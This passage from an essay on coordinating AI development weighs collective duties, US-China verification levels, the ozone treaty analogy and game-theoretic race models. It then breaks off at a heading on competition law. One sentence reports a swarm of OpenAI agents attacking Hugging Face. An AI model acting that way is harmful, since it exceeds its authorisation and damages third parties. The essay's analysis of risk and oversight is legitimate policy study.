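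Competing states can face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as competing developers, but no higher authority can fine them. The UN Security Council comes closest to being one because it can order sanctions, but the United States and China are permanent members and can each veto them.

### The regress objection

Developers say that only states can fix the problem. States reply that they are competing too, so an international institution must do it. But no institution has the authority to limit AI development in both the United States and China. A duty assigned to an institution that does not exist falls on nobody, and an existing institution without the power to act cannot have the duty either, because no body has a duty to do what it cannot do. Someone might answer that the world ought to create the institution, but "the world" is another unorganised group, so this answer still does not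 identify an agent that has the duty.

The international relations scholar Erskine, in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect*, has the same worry about military intervention to stop mass atrocities. She quotes two UN secretaries-general, Ban Ki-moon, who said that "the international community" had a moral responsibility to stop the bloodshed in Syria, and Kofi Annan, who called it guilty over the genocide in Rwanda. Erskine doubts that the international community can act at all, so she thinks such statements leave it unclear who should have done what.

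On her account, an organisation can have duties of its own if it has an identity beyond that of its members, a way to make decisions that some members may oppose, the means to carry out those decisions, continuity over time, and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states meet these conditions, and she thinks the UN does too. But an organisation can have a duty to do something only if it is independent enough of other agents to do it. The UN can therefore have a duty to gather evidence and bring governments together, but probably not a duty to cap AI progress in a country that can veto the cap.

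A coalition of the willing is a temporary group of states that choose to act together on one problem. It fails Erskine's test because it has no settled procedure for overruling a member. Before it forms, there is also nothing to assign a duty to. Stephanie Collins disagrees in *Are ‘Coalitions of the Willing’ Moral Agents?* (2014), arguing that some coalitions can be agents and using one between the United States, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as an example. Their dispute affects who deserves the blame when an existing coalition behaves badly, but it matters less for AI because the coalition most people want does not exist yet.

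Erskine answers the regress by extending to states the duty to organise that Virginia Held gives the passers-by at the collapsed building. When no existing body will act, each state that could help form a group able to act has a duty to do so. The group can be informal at first, because building or reforming a permanent organisation may take longer than the emergency allows. A loose coalition needs only compatible interests, a willingness to cooperate and some way to deliberate. Erskine also argues that sharing a responsibility does not dilute it. States that can achieve more together are responsible for more, and those that never tried to form a coalition may deserve blame along with those that caused the harm.

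Erskine thinks the coalition's members still have a duty to build permanent institutions to take over from it, because informal groups are bad at learning from their mistakes and at coordinating complicated work. In Held's example, the neighbours should dig the man out and then make sure the town has safe buildings and an ambulance service.

Giving existing states the duty to create an institution stops the regress, but this works less well for AI than for a rescue. Thirty willing states can protect a threatened population even if a hundred others don't take part. They can't slow frontier AI development if none of them has a frontier developer, and the states that would have to slow down are the least willing to join. The United States or China can also claim that it can't form a coalition because the other refuses, but this is convincing only if it has made an offer the other could reasonably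 accept.

Erskine also thinks Held was too lenient with the passers-by. If every plan they proposed would have saved the man, each should have been willing to give up his own and follow another. Disagreement is a better excuse when a wrong move could bring down the rest of the building. A shared incident report is like the first case, since almost any format would be better than none. A cap on AI progress is more like the second. If only one side obeyed it, everyone could end up worse off, so governments have a better reason to argue about its design.

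### Four levels of agreement

Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay divides its last step, coordination with authoritarian governments, into four levels. A Chinese summary, 新智元's *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), presents the lowest as the most realistic and says the third is where an agreement would start to touch the core of the problem. The levels run from bans on narrow uses to a full pause, and each demands more from verification than the one before:

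| Level | What somebody would have to verify |
|---|---|
| Ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as biological weapons | That no government is secretly using AI for the forbidden purpose |
| Common tests for dangerous abilities before release | That each developer ran the agreed tests on the model it actually released |
| Global cap on how fast AI can improve AI | How developers use their models and computing power inside the company |
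| Full pause | Where all the large collections of AI chips are, and that none is training a new frontier model |

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows how little verification states will sometimes accept. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing it. An agreement to stop AI from helping terrorists make such weapons would be easier to keep, because neither the United States nor China gains when terrorists succeed.

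To run shared tests, each government could test its own developers' models and let the other side, or a neutral laboratory, repeat a sample of the tests. Many tests only require asking a model questions, so a developer wouldn't have to hand over its weights. But pre-release tests would miss models that a company uses only internally, and the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer was dangerous before any release.

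A cap on self-improvement would cover internal use, so it would be far more valuable and far harder to check. Cheating would also bring a larger advantage. Suppose the cap lets AI double in ability every six months, on some agreed measure, and one country secretly doubles every five. After two years, the honest country's AI is 16 times as capable as at the start and the other's is about 28 times as capable, a lead of nearly five months at the permitted pace. A difference of one month per doubling would be hard to notice from outside. Inspectors would need something like the access that embedded evaluators have at Anthropic, in both Chinese and American companies.

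A pause is simpler in one respect, because any large training run breaks it and nobody has to measure the speed of progress. Inspectors would still have to account for chips that serve existing customers, since those chips could also train a new model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft treaty of this kind, which would limit the scale of training and track chips to enforce the limit. The paper acknowledges that the treaty would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information through verification, and would be costly for industry and financial markets. It recommends the treaty anyway, arguing that racing to superintelligence is riskier. Amodei opposes a pause, although it is the top level of his scale.

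A government can do some checking without the other side's permission. Satellites can spot a new data centre and estimate its power supply, but their images don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Spies and whistleblowers may reveal what goes on inside. The blogger josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, surveys both these unilateral methods and those that need cooperation. The scenario that combines them begins after a "warning shot", an incident alarming enough to change what governments will accept. This big assumption suggests that political will may be scarcer than verification methods.

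### How Beijing and Washington answered

China's government described the September calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook, according to the TechRadar feature *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. In that remark, Guo objected to how Americans had framed the issue, but he did not say that AI was safe or that China would reject common limits.

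A Chinese columnist, She Zongming, made the complaint more vividly in DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*. The title compares AI to a martial arts manual in a novel by Jin Yong. Fighters kill one another over the manual until a master, Wang Chongyang, invites his rivals to a contest for it, wins, and locks it away without studying it. According to the column, Wang could do this because everyone respected his skill and character, he made no money from the manual, and every school accepted him as a judge. Amodei, who sells AI, does not have that standing. But the columnist thinks the fears about AI are well founded, so the column is an argument for a referee other than Amodei.

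Before September, Chinese commentators had considered an international pause. A commentary from Fudan University on Anthropic's earlier proposal for a conditional pause noted that both the United States and China would have to take part. It also described the proposal as part of a longer history of Anthropic building a "safety narrative" about itself.

In Washington, the objection was that China would catch up. President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China on AI and added, "I want to keep it that way". He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI. His position may not be popular. In an AP-NORC poll that josefely cites, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent that the pace was about right, and 8 per cent that it was too slow.

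Trump's objection is strong against a slowdown by the United States alone, but much weaker against a verified slowdown by both countries. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind. If both countries slow to half speed, China needs a year to reach the point where the United States is today, so the American lead doubles from six months to a year.

China has good reason to be wary of an equal slowdown, which would keep it in second place for longer. Amodei also wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a request to accept a permanent disadvantage. Letting China catch up during the slowdown would address that complaint, but Trump says he will not allow it. So even if both governments wanted to avoid a disaster, and each could verify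 what the other was doing, they would still have to bargain over who ends up ahead.

John Strand, who owns an American security company, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will too. That describes an assurance game. He compared the moment to the nuclear arms race, in which the dangers eventually became serious enough for rivals to start talking about limits. That precedent is encouraging, although the talks began only after both sides had built the weapons.

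### What was in place by December 2026

The United States and China had at least agreed to tell each other about accidents. Amodei welcomed White House steps, taken around a Chinese state visit in September, to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encourage further cooperation. Some American think tanks wanted more. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September talks on AI to define urgent safety concerns, share research and discuss pacing itself. IFP recommended that they write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance, to make a later agreement possible. A hotline could help even though it doesn't limit AI development, because a government that hears about its rival's accidents has more reason to believe that the rival is worried too.

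Other governments have formed something close to a coalition of the willing. On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, and published the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

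*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions.

The signatories made three main commitments. They will develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They accept that everyone involved is accountable according to their role, and the developers among them promise to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. They will also share warnings about serious incidents and give whistleblowers confidential channels.

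Many of these commitments allow considerable discretion. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in keeping with existing arrangements. On incidents, the signatories recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The text has no deadline and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. The text addresses misuse and loss of control but not how fast anyone may improve a model, so it would do little about the race itself even if everyone signed and obeyed it.

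The signatories could do more than one would expect from the size of their own AI industries. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other equipment and materials that chip makers need. The United Kingdom has one of the most experienced government testing institutes, and Google DeepMind is based in London. These states cannot order American or Chinese developers to slow down, but on Erskine's account their combined abilities increase each state's duty. They could fund verification tools and agree on tests and on conditions for supplying chip-making machines.

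The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that a coalition of democracies like the one Amodei proposes would be too narrow for risks on the scale he describes. It calls for a UN General Assembly process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems. It also argues that the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks should have a central role in setting standards. This proposal resembles Erskine's second duty, to replace makeshift groups with permanent institutions. But it faces the regress objection again, because the General Assembly cannot impose such a body on a country that refuses to let it in.

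On 23 November, at the end of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

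The next day, he told the Security Council that the UN already had two bodies to build on. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) identifies them as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gives them all the same evidence. Neither body can restrain a developer or a state. But Guterres addressed his request to the member states, which are agents that can act on it, so the regress objection does not defeat his request.

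### How competitors agreed to protect the ozone layer

States have sometimes accepted shared limits on a profitable industry, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful case. Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Each country gained from selling CFCs while the whole world shared the damage. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply, and European producers competed with it for export markets.

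Distrust of motives was as common then as it is now. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some Europeans suspected the United States of using an environmental scare to help its chemical companies, which they thought had substitutes ready. After about nine months of formal talks, the negotiators still agreed that industrial countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

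Substitutes made this affordable, and regulation helped to create them. DuPont had looked for alternatives to CFCs in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, because they would cost more and few customers would buy them unless governments limited CFCs. In 1986 the company came out in favour of international limits. Once the limits were law, DuPont and its rivals could expect to sell the substitutes, which then made stricter regulation possible.

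The treaty also used trade to discourage countries from staying outside. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members and later restricted exports to them. Joining therefore became more attractive as more countries joined. Suppose a country saves $10 million a year by staying out but loses $1 million in trade for each member. It gains $5 million overall if the treaty has five members, but loses $10 million if it has twenty. The treaty could not take effect until at least eleven countries, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being bound by a treaty with too few members to work.

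Poorer countries had used few CFCs and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, which did not persuade China and India to join. In 1990 the members created a fund, mostly with money from industrial countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was 160 million dollars, with 80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since paid out billions, and every UN member state now belongs to the treaty.

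Scientists have detected cheating. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions soon fell again. Inspectors had not found the factories, but anybody with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air.

### Which of these conditions an AI agreement has

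| Condition | Ozone treaty | AI at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other chemicals could do most of the same jobs | Existing models stay on sale if development slows, but nothing replaces the advantage of being first |
| Trade measures | Members cut off trade in CFCs with outsiders, who could restore it by joining | A few companies control the supply of advanced chips, but no country can lift export controls by accepting safety limits |
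| Funding | A fund paid poorer countries to comply | The Barbados summit called for investment and shared computing power in the Global South, with no link to limits on development |

There are no real substitutes for the AI systems that an agreement would restrict. Pacing development makes this less of a problem, since customers keep the models they have and get better ones somewhat later. A method for building equally capable AI that was reliably safe would be a true substitute, and a firm limit might encourage companies to look for one, much as the limits on CFCs did. But a government that wants the most powerful AI for military reasons wants superiority over its rivals, and no safe product can give that to both sides.

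This difference probably matters more than any other. In the late 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits of about 3.6 trillion dollars, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths, at a cost of 21 billion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the benefits would have been about 1.4 trillion even if the United States had cut its CFCs alone. On those estimates, restraint was the country's best choice whatever others did, so it faced neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game. Trump evidently sees the AI race very differently. Diplomats in 1987 did not have to wait for the payoffs to look different, but Trump's view of them could still change, especially after a serious accident.

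Verification is also harder for AI. A secret CFC factory did its damage slowly and left a trace in the atmosphere, so other countries had years to notice and respond. A secret training run leaves no such trace and could benefit its developer within months.

Funding matters less to China than it did in 1990, since China can pay for its own AI research. But offers of money and computing power could still persuade countries with little AI industry to adopt common standards and refuse to host developers trying to avoid them. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI processors. A government could limit access to such a pool to those who follow safety rules, though nobody at the summit appears to have proposed that.

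Trade offers the most leverage for an AI agreement, because frontier models need enormous numbers of advanced chips and fewer companies can make those than could make CFCs. But the ozone treaty's trade restrictions worked as an incentive because any country could escape them by joining. The American chip controls are meant to keep China behind, so they give China no incentive to behave well. To create one, the United States and its allies would have to sell more chips to a rival that accepted limits and inspectors, and stop if it turned the inspectors away. Those chips would also help the rival to race if it later broke its word, so it would be safer to start with small shipments to data centres that inspectors could visit.

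## Whether one developer's restraint changes the risk

An agreement between governments could take years, and until then each developer has to decide how fast to go. The argument that nobody is obliged to act depends on the premise that a developer cannot lower the risk by holding back alone. If that premise is true, developers probably have no duty to slow down unilaterally, but they still have other duties, such as being honest about risks.

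### Small contributions and small chances

In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued that it is a mistake to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. On the equal-share view, each has saved five people, so the fifth rescuer seems right to stay even if they could save someone elsewhere by leaving. But the fifth rescuer's presence saved nobody. Parfit concluded that what matters is the difference a person makes. By the same reasoning, if one of five equal developers slowed down, the total risk would not necessarily fall by a fifth. It might fall by more, fall by less, or even rise.

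In 1984, Parfit thought that an act that makes no difference can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. If two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would kill him, neither gunman makes a difference, but together they kill him. Parfit (1988) called this view his own mistake in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft. He now held that consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, need only consider the expected results of each person's own act, meaning its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability.

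The draft also shows why the best choice can be one that is certain not to produce the best outcome. Ten miners are trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, nobody knows which, and rescuers can close only one of three floodgates. Closing the first saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine in either case. If the two shafts are equally likely, closing either of the first two gates saves five people on average, so the rescuers should close the third.

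In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) applied expected value to contributions that seem too small to matter. For example, a butcher might not notice one chicken more or less, but order another crate of 25 whenever 25 have sold. A shopper who buys a chicken then has a 24 in 25 chance of changing nothing and a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average, the purchase adds one chicken to the butcher's orders, just as it would if the butcher replaced each chicken as it sold. Kagan thought that supposed cases of harm without any such trigger are misdescribed.

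The philosopher Julia Nefsky replied that there need not be a trigger. Suppose a thousand people each turn up a torture machine by an amount too small for the victim to feel. The victim ends up in agony, but "worse pain" is vague, so there may be no single turn that made the pain worse. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), a blog post on Nefsky's reply, defends the consequentialist answer that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few trigger large ones, and that the expected result is much the same in both cases.

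Nefsky's second objection applies even where there is a trigger. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) explains, it draws on Budolfson's point that supply chains contain buffers. If a shop throws away some unsold chickens every week, buying one may only mean that one fewer is thrown away, and the chance of triggering an order may be far below 1 in 25. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), Budolfson argues on such grounds against Kagan, Parfit and others who rely on expected consequences.

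Most of this dispute doesn't affect frontier developers, because there are so few of them. If a disaster would kill all eight billion people alive, restraint that made it less likely by a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average. Buffers are a more serious problem. A rival just behind the leader could absorb the effect of the leader's restraint, much as the shop's waste absorbs the effect of a shopper's decision not to buy a chicken. Unlike the shopper's decision, the leader's restraint could also make things worse, by giving the lead to a company that takes greater risks.

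### A race between two developers

Suppose A and B are racing to build a very powerful system, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The numbers are invented:

| | A's chance of winning | Risk if A wins | Risk if B wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 60% | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| **A restrains itself and stays close** | 40% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| **A restrains itself and falls far behind** | 10% | 5% | 30% | 27.5% |

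The total risk is the sum of each developer's chance of winning multiplied by its risk. If both race, that is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30, or 24 per cent. If A restrains itself and wins with probability *w*, the total is 5*w* + 30(1 − *w*), or 30 − 25*w* per cent, which is below 24 when *w* is above 0.24. So A's restraint lowers the total risk even if it cuts A's chance of winning by more than half, from 0.6 to 0.25.

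The break-even point depends heavily on B. Let *p* be A's chance of winning if both race, *a* its risk when racing, *r* its risk under restraint, and *b* B's risk, with *r* lower than *b*. Restraint lowers the total if

*w* > *p*(*b* − *a*) / (*b* − *r*).

If B's risk is 60 per cent instead of 30, A's chance of winning has to stay above about 44 per cent for restraint to help. If B's risk is 20 per cent, the same as A's when racing, the break-even point is zero, and restraint helps as long as A has any chance of winning. If B's risk is lower still, restraint helps even if A is then certain to lose. A developer can therefore cite the danger of handing the lead to someone worse as a reason not to hold back only if it is safer than its rivals.

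The example leaves out any effect that A's restraint has on B. Suppose A falls back to a 10 per cent chance of winning, and B, under less pressure, takes enough extra care to cut its risk from 30 per cent to 25. The total risk is then 23 per cent, and A's restraint has helped. If B instead becomes overconfident and its risk rises to 35 per cent, the total is 32. In this example, a five-point change in B's risk affects the total about as much as everything A does.

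The example also assumes that the loser's system is harmless. That would be reasonable if the first very powerful system let its owner stop everyone else. But if both companies finish their systems and either system could independently cause a disaster, the risk is 44 per cent when both race and 33.5 per cent when A restrains itself. In that case, it doesn't matter who finishes first, and A's restraint lowers the overall risk however risky B's system is, unless it makes B more reckless.

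### How many months a developer can spare

Developers usually measure a lead in months, and the public evidence about leads is thin. Amodei estimates that a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies from one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The economist Li Gan has written several papers on slowing AI development that use figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. One of them, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), reports the group's estimate that a rival would catch up in roughly twelve months if the leaders stopped. A related paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), gives the follower a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, and says these are judgments from a worked scenario, not measurements. A follower might well need longer than its lag to catch up, for instance if it has fewer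 chips.

To tell whether a delay is too long, one has to estimate how much it changes a company's chance of winning. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a formula in which each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's head start multiplies them by about 2.5. Gan chose the figure of 1.08, rather than measuring it, so that the companies in the model would spend half their computing power on research.

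In the race above, A starts with odds of 60 to 40. The table shows the total risk if A delays, A's own risk falls to 5 per cent, and B carries on as before. The last column assumes that each month matters much more, multiplying the odds by 1.5.

| A's delay | Total risk if a month multiplies the odds by 1.08 | Total risk if a month multiplies them by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None, and A keeps racing | 24% | 24% |
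| Six weeks | 16% | 18% |
| Six months | 18% | 27% |
| Twelve months | 21% | 30% |

A could delay for more than a year and a half in the gentler race before restraint did more harm than good, but for less than four months in the more decisive one. Nobody knows which race is closer to the truth, though a short delay does fairly well in both.

A six-week delay would probably not cut a developer's risk from 20 per cent to 5, but a smaller cut can still lower the total risk. In the more decisive race, the total falls if the delay brings A's own risk below 17 per cent, and in the gentler race, below about 19.5 per cent. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is therefore easier to defend than a year's pause, provided that the company used the time to make its next model safer. The strong position of OpenAI's Astra models, despite the slowdown the company announced in August, suggests that a company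 can delay briefly without losing its place.

### Racing to the precipice

The example assumes that A chooses to be careful. In the oldest well-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of *n* teams chooses how careful to be, given what the others do. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

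A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins safely, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More rivals and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because the race then depends more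 on skill and a team gains less by lowering safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
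| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every column. This can reverse when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. Giving teams more information also raises the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows a rival is close behind has an added reason to cut corners.

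When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, *Δ*, over the second team. The leader chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, taking just enough risk that overtaking it isn't worthwhile for the second team. A leader with a large enough lead can be completely safe and still win.

If the model is extended so that the leader can commit to being more careful than that, a small increase in its caution can raise the risk of disaster, while a large one can lower it. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader would normally choose a safety level of 0.3, which gives a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If it commits to 0.5, the second team can win by choosing just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80 per cent. But if the leader commits to 0.8, the second team can win with a safety level of almost 0.5, and the chance falls to about 50 per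 cent. A very careful leader is easier to overtake, so its rival can win without giving up as much safety.

The model is useful mainly because it shows that the effect of one team's restraint can reverse as the restraint gets stronger. It would be a mistake to base policy directly on the model, because in it each team chooses its level of safety only once, only the winner matters, and no team can see a rival's choice and respond.

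### When safer technology increases the risk

Restraint often includes research on safety, which a developer may share with its rivals. Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe warn in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that sharing it can backfire. They model two states racing to use a risky technology. Each state's knowledge grows by chance over time, from level 1 to level 3, where the technology is completely safe. In every period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states more than losing the race would.

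Making the most powerful version less likely to cause a disaster makes each use of it safer, but it also makes states more willing to use it. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state starts ahead of the other. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, neither state uses any version at first. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the state that is behind still waits. Below 17 per cent, both states use the most powerful version they have at every stage. Reducing that version's risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

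This is risk compensation, and it ends once both states are using their most powerful versions. After that, every further safety improvement makes the race safer. Bitter rivals reach that point sooner, so safety research is more likely to help when enmity is high. Frontier developers already use their most capable models internally and sell them to the public, which suggests that most safety research would reduce the danger. The exception would be a method that led a company to train or release a model it had been holding back.

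In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, whether slowing down reduces the danger depends on the rival. A state that is behind, desperate to win and capable enough to have a chance may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely because it understands the technology better. In one example, the risk of each attempt falls from 11 per cent to 1. Letting such a rival catch up could therefore reduce the danger. But when enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind is too weak to have much chance, that state tends to wait and to take risks only once it draws level. Letting it catch up would then increase the danger.

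A leader thus needs to know how being behind affects its rival's behavior. If the leader slows down, a rival that was cutting corners to catch up may take fewer risks, but one that was holding back because it had little hope of winning may start to take more.

### How rivals respond

Models from 2026 cover the rival's response in more detail. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may settle into either racing or pacing when risk is moderate, and a slowdown by the leader can start a period of joint pacing. The leader slows to the rate at which safety research advances, the follower races until it catches up, and then both keep to the slower pace. The follower's initial racing is therefore expected and doesn't show that the leader's slowdown has failed.

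The same slowdown fails if the rival will race regardless. The leader gets a short safe period but loses its lead. In one numerical example, this outcome costs the leader only about 1.5 per cent of its expected profits compared with racing from the start. If the danger is great enough, a brief slowdown is profitable even against a rival that never stops, because the leader values its own survival. But a leader whose models are already far ahead of safety research may keep racing because safety research would take too long to catch up.

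Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose internal models stay hidden until release. The longer the delay before release, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival finds out. At middling levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues find that information is dangerous, but their teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. Firms that can respond over time also use information to check whether a rival is keeping to the slower pace.

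In Gan's model of the race, three equally capable companies start out spending half their computing power on making AI more capable, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one cuts that research to almost nothing, its rivals reduce theirs to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to the same very low level would bring it down to 6 per cent. Gan stresses that one company's restraint achieves only 27 per cent of what the common rule would. That is a good argument for a common rule, but reducing the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points is still substantial.

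About 14 of those 18 points come from the restrained company's own caution, and the other four from its rivals slowing down. Rivals may speed up instead. When one of three companies slows down slightly, the other two also slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times what each company would keep anyway, and speed up if it is less.

The result also depends on assumptions that favour restraint. Each company's work adds a third of the danger no matter who wins, and all three are equally careful, so slowing down cannot give a less careful company the lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar limitation, because its two players are identical and learn about safety at the same fixed rate. The starting figure of 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan treats it as the upper end of a range.

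There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified AI race became more likely to choose unsafe development once their competitor had done so. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices once the experimenters controlled for the history of play and who was ahead. Companies with shareholders may behave differently from people in a laboratory, but the finding makes it less plausible that a rival's carelessness is fixed. If carelessness spreads, a developer that refuses to be careless first may keep others careful for longer.

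### When a developer ought to slow down alone

A developer with a clear lead has the strongest duty, because it can give up some of that lead and still finish first. If it is four months ahead and a month's delay would make its next model noticeably safer, it can hardly claim that the delay would achieve nothing. Anthropic accepts this much in its current policy, where it promises to delay when it has a highly capable model and no competitor is close. The duty weakens as the lead shrinks but does not disappear, since even in a close race a delay of a few weeks may improve safety somewhat without much harm to the developer's position.

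The duty also depends on how careful the rivals are, and a developer is likely to misjudge this in its own favour. Suppose A believes that B's risk is 60 per cent when it is really 20. A will think its restraint helps only if it keeps at least a 44 per cent chance of winning, when in fact any restraint that left it in the race would help. A shared auditor could correct this mistake by comparing the two companies, and a developer that says it is racing because a rival is careless should want that comparison.

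A company in fourth place has less influence over who wins, so it has a weaker excuse for staying in the race. If it has a 5 per cent chance of winning and is more careless than the leaders, its withdrawal passes that chance to safer companies. If every system adds to the danger, not just the winner's, a fourth careless system increases the risk even if it never catches up.

Restraint usually does more good when rivals can see it, particularly if they would prefer joint restraint, as in an assurance game. A developer that slows down should therefore say so, let outsiders confirm it, and say how long it expects to continue. Publicity is risky if a rival would use the chance to get ahead, and in that case a developer might sensibly tell an evaluator first. But a rival can't return restraint it doesn't know about. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 61 per cent if the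 company slowed down without anyone noticing, compared with 57 per cent if others noticed.

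## Whether competition law prevents developers from agreeing

Restraint usually does more good when several developers show it together, but developers say that competition law may stop them from agreeing to it. If the law does prohibit an agreement, they have a fair excuse for not making one, and this excuse is partly sound. American law seriously hinders private agreements on the pace of AI development, hinders joint safety research much less, and does not hinder a company that slows down by itself.

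### What the Sherman Act prohibits

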